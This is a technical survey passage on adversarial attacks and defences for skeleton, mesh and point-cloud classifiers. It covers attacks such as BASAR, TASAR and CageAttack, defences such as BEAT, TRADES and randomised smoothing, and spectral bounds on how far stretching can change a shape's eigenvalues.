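A filter that rejects skeletons with impossible joint angles or changing bone lengths would be nearly useless against BASAR for ST-GCN on HDM05, because almost all of the attack's motions there have possible joint angles and constant bone lengths. A cleaning step that moves unnatural inputs towards natural ones would also do little, because it would barely change these motions.

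The low figures for MS-G3D do not mean that a filter would protect it. The strict test compares each bone with the same bone in the original motion, which a defender doesn't have. A real filter would have to look for bones that change length over time, while tolerating tracking errors. BASAR's untargeted attacks on MS-G3D on HDM05 changed bone lengths by 1.78% on average, or about 4 mm on a 25 cm forearm. Good motion capture might detect a change that small, but a depth camera probably wouldn't.

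Diao, Shao and colleagues also call their motions "implementable", meaning that a person could in principle perform them in front of a camera, but they do not test this. The attack calculates a change to one recorded clip, and nobody repeats a kick with exactly the same timing and joint angles. A performed attack would have to work despite both this variation and tracking errors.

### TASAR: an attack without queries

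*TASAR* (Diao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) assumes still less access, since the attacker cannot query the target and must rely on a substitute. The researchers found that perturbing a network's parameters changes the loss much more abruptly in a skeleton classifier than in an image classifier. Attacks on such a sensitive network tend to exploit details that other networks do not share.

The attack leaves a trained substitute classifier unchanged and attaches three small networks to its output. It draws 20 slightly noisy versions of each and follows their combined gradient, which smooths out some of the abrupt changes. To improve transfer, it also accounts for how moving a joint in one frame affects its velocity and acceleration in later frames. The attack does not keep bone lengths fixed and only limits the change in each coordinate to 0.01.

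Across seven networks on NTU60 and its larger successor NTU120, TASAR's untargeted attacks transferred 35.5% of the time on average, with individual results ranging from 15% to 67%. Under the same limit, the average was about 12% for SMART and about 27% for the best general-purpose attack. TASAR's attacks with a chosen target label transferred only 7 to 9% of the time on NTU60. Diao, Wu and colleagues show examples, such as a throw that a network labels "lie down", but they report no study with viewers. Without such a study or a limit on bone lengths, it is unclear how many of the successful motions would look normal.

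### Training on natural and unnatural motions

Adversarial training helped mesh classifiers only modestly. In the 2022 paper, Diao, Wang and colleagues tried a version for skeletons that mixes three kinds of example: unaltered motions, adversarial motions that respect the natural constraints, and adversarial motions that ignore them. Three weights, which sum to 1, set how much each kind counts. The researchers expected natural examples to improve ordinary accuracy and unnatural ones to add robustness.

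The table shows the results on HDM05 when SMART generated the training examples. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered motions, then accuracy under 200 steps of SMART. TRADES is an adversarial training method from image recognition designed to balance these two accuracies.

| Network | Ordinary training | TRADES | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 87.2% / 0.6% | 85.8% / 65.8% | 91.0% / 62.3% |
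| MS-G3D | 94.4% / 1.5% | 90.0% / 84.3% | 93.8% / 84.8% |
| SGN | 94.1% / 22.6% | 91.2% / 36.5% | 93.9% / 48.4% |
| FR-HEAD | 93.4% / 4.9% | 93.0% / 76.3% | 93.2% / 75.9% |

Mixed training makes classifiers much more robust, but TRADES achieves most of the same gain. The main advantage of mixed training is that it reduces accuracy on unaltered motions little, if at all. This seems to be due to the natural adversarial examples. When ST-GCN was trained on unaltered motions and natural adversarial ones, it scored 90.6% on unaltered motions and 64.3% under attack. When the adversarial motions were unnatural, it scored 85.3% and 62.8%.

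Mixed training also made BASAR's results much easier to spot. Without its projection step, BASAR changed bone lengths by an average of 0.7% to fool ST-GCN before mixed training and by 48% afterward.

When the paper used BASAR's motions for training, ST-GCN's accuracy was 47.5% after 50 steps of SMART but 92.6% after 200 steps. A longer attack should not be that much weaker, so those figures are poor evidence of robustness. However, in an adaptive test of the SMART-trained networks, averaging the gradient over several nearby motions lowered accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. All these tests use HDM05, which has only five performers, and a random split puts the same performers in the training and test sets.

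### BEAT and the problem of small gradients

*Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2022) presents BEAT, a defence for operators who cannot retrain their classifier. BEAT keeps the original network, adds several small networks that each adjust the original's output, and averages their predictions. During training, it generates altered motions and favours those with bone lengths, velocities and accelerations close to the originals, so it does not depend on any particular attack.

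BEAT changed ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point in the main tests, and it made SMART less successful on every network and dataset. With five added networks, the success rate of SMART after 1,000 steps fell from 97% to 20% against MS-G3D on HDM05, but only from 100% to 85% against ST-GCN on NTU120. Adding more networks lowered the success rate further. Against SGN on NTU60, it was 96% with one added network, 40% with five and 27% with seven.

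BASAR still succeeded every time, so Wang, Diao and colleagues measured how much it had to change the motions. For ST-GCN on HDM05, the average change in joint position rose only from 0.77 to 0.82, and 78% of the motions still satisfied the natural constraints, down from 91%.

Averaging over more networks brings BEAT's gradients closer to zero, which Wang, Diao and colleagues regard as a source of its robustness. But a tiny gradient may only hide the direction of a harmful change from the attacker without making the change harmless. They tested for this with an attack that averages gradients over nearby motions, and it did at most 3.5 percentage points better than SMART. The test could have missed the problem, though, because averaging helps when gradients are noisy but does little when they are close to zero.

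TASAR later attacked BEAT through undefended substitutes. The table compares its results with those of the earlier white-box test for cases where the substitute has the same design as the defended network.

| Dataset and network | White-box SMART on BEAT | SMART through a substitute | TASAR through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDM05, ST-GCN | 61.5% | 80.1% | 92.2% |
| HDM05, MS-G3D | 20.2% | 82.4% | 100% |
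| NTU60, ST-GCN | 63.0% | 74.0% | 98.0% |
| NTU60, MS-G3D | 32.3% | 79.7% | 100% |

An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one who uses a substitute. Here the substitute attack worked better in every case, although it ran for only 200 steps under a strict limit. This is probably because BEAT leaves the original classifier's parameters unchanged, so a motion that fools the original often fools the defended version too. Sun and colleagues found the same warning sign, a substitute attack outperforming a full-access one, in an adversarially trained point-cloud network.

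TASAR succeeded against BEAT 20 to 60% of the time when the substitute network's design differed from the target's. It succeeded only 3 to 20% of the time against networks trained with TRADES, whether or not the designs matched. This reverses the ranking from the white-box tests, where TRADES failed almost completely against SMART on NTU60 and NTU120. For an operator who expects transfer attacks, retraining the network, as TRADES does, looks safer than adding to it, as BEAT does.

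### Attacks and defences in 2026

The strongest recent attack uses a diffusion model that has learned the natural motions of each class. In *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that a motion can be close to the original and still look unnatural. Their attack picks a wrong label and uses the diffusion model to shift the motion towards it, while limiting how far the motion drifts from the original. It queries the classifier only to decide when to stop, so it doesn't need the classifier's gradients.

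The new attack succeeded against classifiers that used randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input. Its success rate was 99.8% on HDM05 and 100% on both NTU60 and 100STYLE, a clean dataset of movement styles. SMART averaged 73%, 68% and 34% on the same datasets. On 100STYLE, the new attack also changed bone lengths less than SMART did, with a variation score of 3.06 against 3.96. On the noisier NTU60, it changed them slightly more, at 39.9 against 36.9.

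This result is serious evidence against randomised smoothing, which had already been weak in the tests of BEAT. Chang and colleagues did not test BEAT or mixed training. Their definition of an imperceptible attack requires only that people cannot pick out the altered motions when they see them mixed with unaltered ones, so a motion that has really become another action would still qualify. This risk is greatest for 100STYLE, where the label describes the manner of moving and the attack is designed to shift the motion towards a different manner.

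*QCLR* (2026) proposes an add-on module to make skeleton classifiers trained without labels more robust to adversarial attacks. The module uses quantisation, which replaces continuous values with a limited set of values.

### From skeletons to surfaces

Smooth mesh attacks depend on the idea that people may accept a large coordinated movement more readily than a small disjointed one, and the evidence from human observers is better for skeletons than for meshes. Work on skeletons also shows that plausibility checks can fail, because some adversarial inputs are plausible. Both findings are most relevant to classifiers of body pose. Animation software moves a body mesh by attaching its vertices to bones, so a BASAR motion could be used to generate a sequence of ordinary-looking bodies, each nearly isometric to the original. The 2019 paper on CIASA rendered bodies from altered skeletons and reports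 that the resulting videos also misled recognition, but nobody appears to have given such bodies to a mesh or point-cloud classifier.

The results apply less directly to classifying identity or species, which bending doesn't change. Because a skeleton has no skin, experiments on skeletons also can't test whether a network is sensitive to dents, to the choice of triangles or to the movement of sample points along a surface. Success rates for attacks on 75 coordinates per frame are a poor guide to success rates on a FAUST body, which has 20,670 coordinates. The bone-length rule has only an approximate counterpart on a surface, because skin stretches.

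## How deformable shapes differ from images and rigid objects

Most of the differences between a 3D classifier of faces or animals and an image classifier also apply to 3D classifiers of rigid objects, such as tables and cars. This makes it easy to confuse the effects of deformability with the effects of classifying a surface instead of an image.

### Noise on surfaces and in pictures

Image attacks usually rely on noise that changes every pixel slightly. Wen and colleagues argue that people overlook this noise because the picture's own patterns dominate and the noise has no meaningful pattern. Changes are easier to notice on a surface without texture, where people judge shape from cues such as shading and outline. A point cloud has no shading, and a few stray points make its outline look spiky.

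Shading also amplifies noise on a surface. Noise in an image changes brightness directly, whereas noise on a surface changes the slope, which determines brightness. If light falls on a matt surface at 45°, jitter of a tenth of an edge length can tilt a patch by 11° and darken it by about 21%. The same rise and fall spread over twenty edges darkens the surface by less than 2%.

Mariani and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the preference for smoothness may not hold for images, because a gradual change of colour may be easier to spot than fine noise. Even if they are right, the argument from shading doesn't distinguish deformable surfaces from rigid ones, because it explains why attacks should be smooth on a car door as much as on a cheek.

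*MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) attacked image classifiers by changing the shape of rigid objects. The researchers moved the vertices of untextured 3D models, such as aeroplanes and bicycles, rendered the models as pictures, and gave the pictures to two networks trained on photographs. A penalty made neighbouring vertices move together. They used 72 combinations of camera and lighting for each of seven classes, and tried to make the networks mistake each class for each of the other six. On average, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against one network and 99.8% against the other. They also report a user study in which the changes did not affect what people recognised. Smooth deformation can therefore fool an image classifier even when the real object is rigid.

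### The lack of a common grid

3D shapes lack the shared pixel grid of photographs, but this too applies to 3D data in general, not just to deformable shapes. Rampini and colleagues describe the problem as common to graphs, meshes and point clouds. In practice, it is worse in the rigid benchmarks. SMAL animals all have the same vertices in the same order, as do CoMA faces, while two ModelNet40 chairs can differ even in their number of legs.

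Deformability makes it harder to match two scans of the same object. A single rotation and shift can align two scans of a chair, but not two scans of a horse in different poses.

### Smooth attacks on rigid objects

Mariani and colleagues argue that a slight change in volume or bending is hard to notice, especially when people expect the shape to deform. They therefore exclude rigid objects from their method's scope. On a table, for example, a gentle wave across the flat top or one leg thicker than the others would stand out, however smooth the displacement. They suggest that taking account of parts or symmetry might help with rigid objects.

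This claim is only about what people notice. Networks for rigid objects are still vulnerable to smooth deformation, as several attacks show.

Mesh Attack, the 2021 method that Zhang and colleagues also used against MeshNet, penalises sharp creases, uneven vertices and distance from the original shape. With randomly chosen target labels, it succeeded 90% of the time against PointNet, 98% against PointNet++ and 59% against DGCNN. Two earlier attacks that rebuilt the surface from altered points succeeded only 4 to 20% of the time. Zhang and colleagues 3D-printed and scanned 15 of the successful meshes, and 12 still fooled PointNet.

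The crease penalty is awkward for rigid objects because it applies to every crease in the altered mesh, including the object's original ones. If two triangles meet at an angle θ, the penalty is (cos θ + 1)², which is 0 on a flat surface and 1 at the right-angled edge of a box. The optimiser can therefore reduce the penalty by rounding off the box. Mariani and colleagues' method avoids this because it smooths only the displacement.

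Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tried to keep rigid objects natural by making the deformation nearly isometric. They call it ε-isometric if it multiplies the length of every short curve on the surface by a factor between 1 − nε and 1 + nε, for some constant n. Because curve lengths are hard to control directly, the attack penalises changes in Gaussian curvature, the product of the strongest and weakest bending at a point. On a mesh, the curvature at a vertex is

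K = (2π − sum of the triangle angles at the vertex) / (area around the vertex).

Six equilateral triangles around a vertex lie flat and give K = 0, while five form a shallow peak and give a positive K.

Gauss proved that every isometry preserves Gaussian curvature. Miao and colleagues need the converse, that a small change in curvature guarantees a small change in length, and they present a proof of it. A flat sheet is a counterexample, because stretching it from 10 cm to 11 cm increases every length in that direction by 10% but leaves its Gaussian curvature at zero everywhere. The proof compares points at the same distance from a centre on both surfaces, which already assumes that the deformation preserves those distances.

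The curvature penalty therefore does not increase when a flat table top widens or a cylindrical leg lengthens. Two other penalties, on uneven vertices and on edges, may limit such changes, but the theorem does not rule them out.

The attack produced the attacker's chosen label 98% of the time against PointNet, over 99% against PointNet++ and 84% against DGCNN. Mesh Attack's rates in the same tests were 88%, 95% and 67%. Miao and colleagues then optimised the shapes to withstand the rotations they found most harmful to the attack, printed 50 of them and scanned the prints. About 80% of the scans fooled PointNet.

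Tang, Wu and colleagues, in *Deep Manifold Attack on Point Clouds via Parameter Plane Stretching* (2023), used an autoencoder that learns to fold a flat grid of 45 × 45 points into the shape of an object. Their Manifold Attack shifts 16 control points to stretch the grid smoothly, and the autoencoder folds the stretched grid. On ModelNet40, the untargeted attack succeeded 94 to 97% of the time against three networks, and 81 to 90% of the time after IF-Defense, which moves the points back towards an estimate of the original surface. The paper doesn't report how often the networks mislabel objects folded from the unstretched grid, so some of this success may come from crude reconstruction.

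These attacks clearly fool the networks, but researchers' criticisms of one another's results suggest that making the deformations look natural was harder. Miao and colleagues describe Mesh Attack's output as severely deformed, with surfaces that pass through themselves. A later paper calls Manifold Attack's deformations highly conspicuous. These criticisms fit Mariani and colleagues' claim, though the critics were promoting attacks of their own.

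### The cage-based attack

That later paper is *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2025). Its method, CageAttack, surrounds the object with a coarse mesh called a cage and deforms the object by moving the cage.

The cage starts as a sphere. The software splits its triangles into smaller ones where the object is most curved or its points are densest, then spends 2,000 iterations fitting the cage to the object. Each point p of the object is a weighted average of the cage's vertices c:

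p = λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂ + … + λₘcₘ,

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. If a point has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three cage vertices, moving the first vertex by 2 cm moves the point by 1 cm. Nearby points have similar weights and so move together. The attacker searches for cage movements with the Carlini–Wagner method. The cage thus does much the same job as Mariani and colleagues' eigenfunctions.

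The untargeted attack had a 100% success rate against all six networks tested on ModelNet40. The table compares it with other attacks in the same paper, including 3D-ADV, an early attack that moves points independently. The curvature score is for attacks on PointNet, and a lower score is meant to indicate a more natural shape. Transfer is the average over ten pairs of networks, with PointNet or DGCNN as the source. The next column gives the range over the six networks.

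| Attack | Curvature score (× 10⁻³) | Average transfer | Success after IF-Defense | Share of viewers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-ADV | 5.1 | 22% | 9–21% | not included |
| Mesh Attack | 5.3 | 54% | 22–68% | not included |
| Near-isometric attack | 4.8 | 25% | 13–22% | 4.5% |
| Manifold Attack | 18.3 | 58% | 54–90% | 9.3% |
| HiT-ADV | 1.3 | 16% | 3–19% | 20.7% |
| CageAttack | 1.2 | 54% | 23–72% | 64.0% |

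On average, CageAttack transfers about as well as Mesh Attack, and it has a much better curvature score. Its transfer rate varies widely, from about 21% when the target was PointMLP to 85% when attacks made for DGCNN were tested on PointNet++. On ShapeNet Part, attacks made for PointNet transferred only 15 to 36% of the time.

"Undefendable" is too strong a word for these results. Randomly deleting 500 of the 1,024 points left the attack's success rate at 68–91%, but IF-Defense reduced it to 23–37% on four of the six networks. IF-Defense helped much less on the other two, PCT and Mamba3D, where the attack still succeeded 72% and 63% of the time.

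The comparison with Manifold Attack is also unreliable. Tang, Du and colleagues list defence results for it on PointNet and DGCNN that match those in the 2023 paper to two decimal places. That paper used 2,025 points per object, and its random deletion removed only 20% of them. The results they list for PointNet++ match the 2023 results for PointConv, a different network.

Results for the near-isometric attack differ even more between papers. Miao and colleagues report that it still fooled PointNet 61% of the time after IF-Defense, whereas the 2025 paper reports 14%. How researchers set up the attack and the defence evidently matters as much as which attack they choose.

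In the user study, ten people looked at 100 samples and picked the most plausible of five altered versions. They chose CageAttack's version most often, by a wide margin, but the best of five may still look wrong, and the participants were not asked to identify the object. The paper's five measures of naturalness also don't show whether people would still recognise it. They describe local properties, such as curvature and the spacing between neighbouring points, and none measures overall displacement, so a table with legs a third longer would probably score well on all of them. Tang, Du and colleagues also printed and rescanned some altered objects, and report that some fooled PointNet, but give no rate.

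### Changing the surface or only the samples

An attacker can also leave the surface alone and change which points represent it. Mariani and colleagues call this an attack on the representation and question how realistic it is, since an attacker might have to miscalibrate a depth sensor or fire lasers at it. Sliding points within their triangles has fooled classifiers of facial expressions and, less often, classifiers of rigid objects such as furniture and vehicles.

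Papers do not always make clear which kind of attack they describe. Tang, Wu and colleagues say that Manifold Attack deforms the underlying surface. But their autoencoder is based on FoldingNet, which maps each grid point to a position in space independently of the others. If a stretched grid stays within the original square, its points land on the same reconstructed surface, only with different spacing. To extend the surface, the attack has to push points beyond the edge of the square, which it can easily do because the square is 0.6 units wide and a control point can move by up to 1 unit along each axis. The high success rate after IF-Defense suggests that the shape usually did change, either in this way or through errors in the reconstruction.

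*Topo-ADV* (2026) presents an attack meant to change an object's topology, meaning its separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. The attack estimates these features from the point cloud by recording the range of scales over which each one persists. On ModelNet40, it succeeded 99.86% of the time against PointNet and 100% against DGCNN. The topological part seems to contribute little, since the attack succeeded 99.19% of the time with the misclassification term alone.

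Topo-ADV removes the part of each movement that is perpendicular to the surface, so a point can move only within its tangent plane. If the surface is curved, the point still leaves it. On a sphere of radius 1, a point that moves 0.1 along the tangent ends up 0.005 outside the sphere, and one that moves 0.55, the largest distance allowed, ends up 0.14 outside. The attack therefore partly resamples the surface and partly deforms it. All of its tests use mainly rigid objects.

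For deformable shapes, whether a perturbation changes the surface matters most when the label is a pose or an expression. The correct label stays the same if the surface does, but a changed surface may show a different pose or expression, so someone needs to check that the label still applies.

### When the correct label may change

The first illustration in Mariani and colleagues' paper shows a body whose label changes from "wide step" to "standing". The FAUST classifier learned from ten distinct poses, with no examples of the stances in between, so its boundary between two labels is partly arbitrary. If the attack stops at a stance that people would disagree about, "standing" is not clearly a mistake.

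The distance the attack moved the body would help to settle this. On FAUST, the average displacement was equivalent to about 8.5 cm on an adult. That is less than a third of the distance between the two original poses if they differ by 30 cm on average, but more than half if they differ by 15 cm. Mariani and colleagues do not report this difference. The attack also need not move the body straight towards the target pose, so equal displacements may affect the correct label differently.

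Mariani and colleagues answer the objection with a figure showing three bodies in different poses, each attacked twice, once with each of the other two poses as the target. They say that a human observer would clearly see one pose in each body and its two altered versions, although the classifier groups the shapes differently. The pictures support this for the six altered bodies, but no viewers labelled them, and the figure can't show how typical they are.

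Asking readers to judge each altered shape without the original beside it is a fair test of whether people notice tampering, but it doesn't ensure that the shape still fits its original label. A body whose step has been narrowed could look natural because it now looks like someone standing.

Uncertain labels would also affect adversarial training, which keeps the original label for every altered shape. If some of the altered bodies have moved into another pose, training teaches the network the wrong label for them. This might contribute to the weak results on FAUST, though the tiny dataset is enough to explain them.

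Changing a shape's pose does not change its species or identity, but changing its proportions may. A smooth displacement can turn a head, and it can just as easily lengthen a muzzle or widen a nose. The risk of changing the true class is small for animals, because a horse would need a great deal of reshaping to look like a hippopotamus, but it is greater for faces. In Mariani and colleagues' targeted attack on CoMA, the average displacement is equivalent to about 3 mm on a head with a surface area of 0.15 m², and a few millimetres at the nose or chin can help to distinguish two people.

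Rampini and colleagues' universal attack is vulnerable for the same reason. It changes the eigenvalues of their horses by up to 2%, which is reassuringly small, since a 1% change in a horse's overall size would have as large an effect. But the attack changes different eigenvalues by different percentages, so it must change the horse's shape as well as its size.

The table sets out how exposed the main experiments are.

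| Experiment | Label | Could the deformation change it? | Evidence that it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mariani and colleagues, bodies | Pose | Yes, directly | Pictures |
| Mariani and colleagues, faces and animals | Identity, species | Through proportions | Pictures |
| Rampini and colleagues | Identity, species | Through proportions | Pictures |
| Stolik and colleagues | Identity, species | Through proportions | Pictures; they concede that some faces changed identity |
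| Belder and colleagues | Kind of object | Through proportions | 79 viewers, who chose the network's label in 4% of answers |
| Cengiz and colleagues | Expression | No, if points stay on the true surface | The construction of the attack |
| Diao, Shao and colleagues | Action | Yes, directly | Viewers, who chose the original label for 67 to 88% of motions |

Up to a third of viewers' answers in the results on actions agreed with the supposedly fooled classifier, so the objection is not just theoretical. A body's pose is the same kind of label as an action, so the published success rates of attacks on pose classifiers may include a similar share of cases in which the classifier was right. Belder and colleagues' figure is the best evidence against the objection, but it comes from a benchmark with classes such as camels, hands and lamps, which people rarely confuse.

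Deforming a rigid object can also make its correct label uncertain. Tang, Wu and colleagues argue that attacks which leave the surface intact exploit a weakness specific to one network, whereas theirs transfers to other networks because it relies on "the ambiguity of the modified shape". But if the shape is ambiguous, another network's answer may be reasonable, and a high transfer rate is then partly a sign that the correct label has changed. In one of their examples, PointNet labels a deformed table as a chair. They suggest that such shapes could occur in the real world, for instance when a cloth is laid on a table or a cap is pressed. This makes the deformation plausible but does not show what people would call the result.

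### Separating deformability from everything else

No published experiment appears to vary how much the objects deform while holding the attack, the network and the size of the perturbation fixed. The comparisons between SHREC11 and ModelNet40 come closest, but those datasets also differ in their classes and number of training examples.

SMAL would allow a cleaner test because it can generate animals in any pose. Mariani and colleagues' training set contains six body shapes in 16 poses for each of five families, or 480 meshes in all. A second set of the same size could contain 96 body shapes per family, all in one standing pose. Researchers could train the same network on each set, then attack both networks on the same standing animals with the same limit on displacement. The two sets would also differ in the variety of body shapes, so a third set with six shapes in one pose would help separate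 that effect.

Training on many poses could make a classifier more or less robust. The classifier may learn to ignore smooth movements, much as networks learn to ignore rotation through data augmentation. But it may also have to rely on smaller cues that don't change with pose, such as the shape of an animal's muzzle, and an attacker might be able to alter those with less movement.

Testing Mariani and colleagues' claim about people would require a different experiment, in which viewers see horses and tables after smooth displacements of the same relative size and say what each object is and whether it looks altered. Viewers in Belder and colleagues' study found man-made objects noisier than animals, which supports the claim. However, the attack in that study was not designed to be smooth, and the man-made objects' sharp edges may explain the difference.

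## Invariant classifiers and certified bounds on deformation

Training on altered shapes makes a classifier more tolerant but can't rule out exceptions, whereas building in an invariance can. If a network receives only the distances between points, rotating a horse doesn't change the input, so it can't change the label. The same is true of bending if the network receives only distances along the surface. An attacker then has to stretch the surface, and for some classifiers one can calculate how much stretching will leave the label unchanged.

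### Attacks by rotation

Point-cloud networks are sensitive to rotation. According to *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019), random rotations of 0.3 radians (17°) lowered PointNet's accuracy from 89.2% to 77.5%, even though its T-net is meant to correct for orientation.

In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) searched for rotations that cause misclassification. By "isometry" they mean rotations and reflections of the whole object, not bending. Their black-box attack divides the possible rotations into 64 ranges, records how often each range has fooled the network so far, and tries the most promising ranges first. They tested it on four point-cloud networks that had trained on rotations about only one axis. With ten tries per object, it fooled them 96 to 98% of the time on ModelNet40. A single try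 worked 80 to 93% of the time, so the search was hardly necessary.

Zhao and colleagues' white-box attack also stretches the object. It multiplies every point by the same matrix A and penalises the largest relative change in squared length, which is zero for a pure rotation. When they limited the initial rotation to 2.81° about each axis, rotation alone fooled PointNet 5.5% of the time, and rotation with stretching fooled it 95.5% of the time. They describe this range of angles as imperceptible, but the stretching was not small, since the average penalty of 0.29 means that the object became about 14% longer or 16% shorter in some direction. Exact invariance to rotation would have stopped only the attacks that relied on rotation alone.

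Training on random rotations is a less demanding defence, but PointNet's average accuracy fell sharply, to 69.5%, when every training object was randomly rotated. Rotation attacks became less successful, but attacks that also stretched the object still worked most of the time.

In *ART-Point*, Wang, Yang and Tao (2022) trained classifiers on the most harmful rotations instead of random ones. Their attack calculates how the loss changes with each of the three rotation angles, then rotates the object about the axis with the largest effect. A rotation that fools the network on one bench often fools it on other benches, so they pooled the rotations by class and applied them to new training objects. This reduced the success rate of rotation attacks from roughly 90–99% to 3–13%. Some attacks still succeed because the network learns the invariance instead of having it built in. However, they argue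 that building in invariance restricts the input or the architecture and tends to lower accuracy on objects that already share a standard orientation.

### What built-in invariance leaves open

Turning each object to a standard orientation first, for instance by lining up its longest direction with the x axis, can make almost any point-cloud network invariant to rotation. This works badly for nearly round objects. If a head is almost as wide as it is deep, a small dent can change which direction is longest, and the alignment then turns the whole head by 90°. A defence against rotation may therefore make the network more sensitive to deformation. Averaging predictions over all plausible orientations reduces this risk.

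*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) shows that if a model has the same symmetries as its task, proving it robust reduces to the usual problem of proving robustness to small perturbations. Invariance alone does not solve that problem. In Kang and colleagues' tests on SHREC11, small vertex movements usually fooled the rotation-invariant RIMeshGNN.

Nobody seems to have published a white-box attack on a classifier that is fully invariant to bending, but tests with random damage suggest that intrinsic inputs are not automatically robust. *Auditing Training-Free 3D Shape Retrieval with Diffused Geodesic Moments* (2026) compares descriptors for finding similar shapes, including the heat and wave kernel signatures, which describe each point using the Laplace–Beltrami eigenvalues and eigenfunctions. On FAUST bodies, the wave kernel signature was brittle when the surface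 was noisy, incomplete or simplified, but performed well after remeshing. The ranking of the other descriptors changed with the dataset and the type of damage.

*RINO* (2026), a rotation-invariant network for matching points between human bodies, tolerated more random noise than its competitors. According to the paper, this is partly because it uses raw coordinates instead of the wave kernel signature, which is sensitive to noise. An intrinsic descriptor such as this signature may therefore change little when a person raises an arm but change a lot when the skin's surface is rough.

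### How far stretching can move the spectrum

The spectrum itself is more predictable. The starting point is the Rayleigh quotient, which measures how quickly a function f varies over a surface:

R(f) = ∫ |∇f|² dA / ∫ f² dA.

For the first non-constant pattern on the paper strip, cos(πx/L), the quotient R(f) is (π/L)², which is also the pattern's eigenvalue. The k-th eigenvalue is the minimum, over all k-dimensional spaces of functions, of the largest R(f) in each space. So if a deformation changes R(f) by at most some factor for every f, it changes every eigenvalue by at most the same factor.

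Suppose a deformation multiplies every length on the surface by a factor between 1/c and c. The gradient ∇f is a change per unit of length, so |∇f|² changes by a factor of at most c². The area of a small patch is a product of two lengths, so it also changes by a factor of at most c². The numerator then changes by at most c⁴ and the denominator by at most c², so the quotient, and with it each eigenvalue, changes by at most c⁶. If c = 1.01, each eigenvalue changes by a factor of at most about 1.06.

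This bound is slightly pessimistic for a surface, because stretching a patch lowers the gradient while it enlarges the area. If the patch stretches by factors a and b in two perpendicular directions, the contribution of the gradient in the first direction changes by a factor of ab/a² = b/a. This is at most c², so the eigenvalues change by a factor of at most c⁴, or about 1.04. The argument also works triangle by triangle on a mesh with fixed connections, so it applies to the eigenvalues that software computes. However, the stretch limit has to hold in every direction within a triangle, not just along its edges, because a thin triangle can become much thinner while its edge lengths hardly change.

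### A guarantee from eigenvalues alone

A classifier that uses only eigenvalues could turn this bound into a guarantee. For example, a hypothetical classifier could store the spectra of some labelled animals and give each new scan the label of the nearest stored animal. The distance between two animals would be the largest difference between the logarithms of their corresponding eigenvalues.

Suppose a scan is 0.05 from the nearest horse and 0.20 from the nearest animal of any other species. A deformation that changes lengths by at most 1% changes each logarithm by at most ln 1.06, or about 0.06. After the attack, the scan is at most 0.11 from the horse and at least 0.14 from any animal of another species, so its label is still "horse". To change the label, an attacker would have to change some lengths by more than 1%, regardless of their computing power or knowledge of the classifier.

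The guarantee limits stretching rather than displacement, so it covers a very different set of attacks from an L2 limit. An attacker can move a leg a long way if the skin around the joint stretches little. On flat skin, a 1% limit rules out jitter of a tenth of an edge length, because this can lengthen an edge by 2%. The limit is also strict on rounded parts. Moving the skin of a thigh with a radius of 8 cm outwards by 0.8 mm stretches it by 1%, which is the limit.

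Ordinary movement can stretch skin by far more than 1%. If a change of pose stretches parts of a horse by 10%, the sharper bound allows its eigenvalues to change by as much as 46%. The classifier can still be accurate because the eigenvalues usually change much less than the bound allows, but it has to learn from examples how they vary with pose. The guarantee covers only the extra stretching that an attacker adds to a scan the classifier would have labelled correctly.

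A classifier that uses only the spectrum discards more than pose. A left hand and its mirror image have the same spectrum. Denting a ping-pong ball by reflecting a cap of the sphere through the plane that cuts it off also preserves the spectrum, because every distance along the surface stays the same, yet a person would notice the dent immediately. Some pairs of surfaces share a spectrum without being isometric, and a classifier that keeps only the first few dozen eigenvalues will confuse many more.

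### Too much invariance

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies this type of failure in image classifiers. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the attacker changes the object enough that people would label it differently, but the classifier keeps the old label. Such examples exploit a classifier's excessive invariance, whereas ordinary adversarial examples exploit its excessive sensitivity.

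The two failures are linked when the distance used to define a small change does not match human judgement. Suppose people still recognise a 3 after some large changes but see a 5 after a smaller one. If designers protect the classifier only against changes smaller than the one that produces the 5, the larger harmless changes may fool it. If they extend the protection to those larger changes, the classifier will call the 5 a 3. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task, because such a distance would make it possible to classify any image by its nearest labelled example.

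Researchers tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% against attackers who can change every pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered 100 digits automatically and 50 by hand, within this limit, to make them look like other digits, then asked 40 people to label them. The classifier agreed with people on 63% of the automatic examples and 12% of the handmade ones, where guessing would score about 10%. The proof of the 87% figure was correct, but it assumed that no change within the limit could alter the true label.

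Maximum stretching is also an imperfect measure of what people see, even when the label is identity rather than pose. Suppose every length on one sister's face is within 3% of the matching length on the other's. If a classifier recognises the first sister and is certified against 3% stretching of her face, it must give the second sister the same name. The certified limit must therefore be below the smallest difference between any two people the system has to tell apart, though it can be larger when the label is species.

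In the digit experiments, training on slightly rotated and shifted images made robust classifiers agree with people more often, but the ones trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended classifier. Similar training could make a face classifier ignore expression but stay sensitive to proportions. This would help only if expression and proportions can be separated, and a swollen cheek could be a change in either.

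### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee for almost any network, whatever its internal design. The defender classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. If the alterations are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the label stays the same for every change of length less than

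r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function and is unrelated to the matrix Φ of eigenfunctions. If σ = 0.2, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.05, then r = 0.1 × (1.28 + 1.64) ≈ 0.29.

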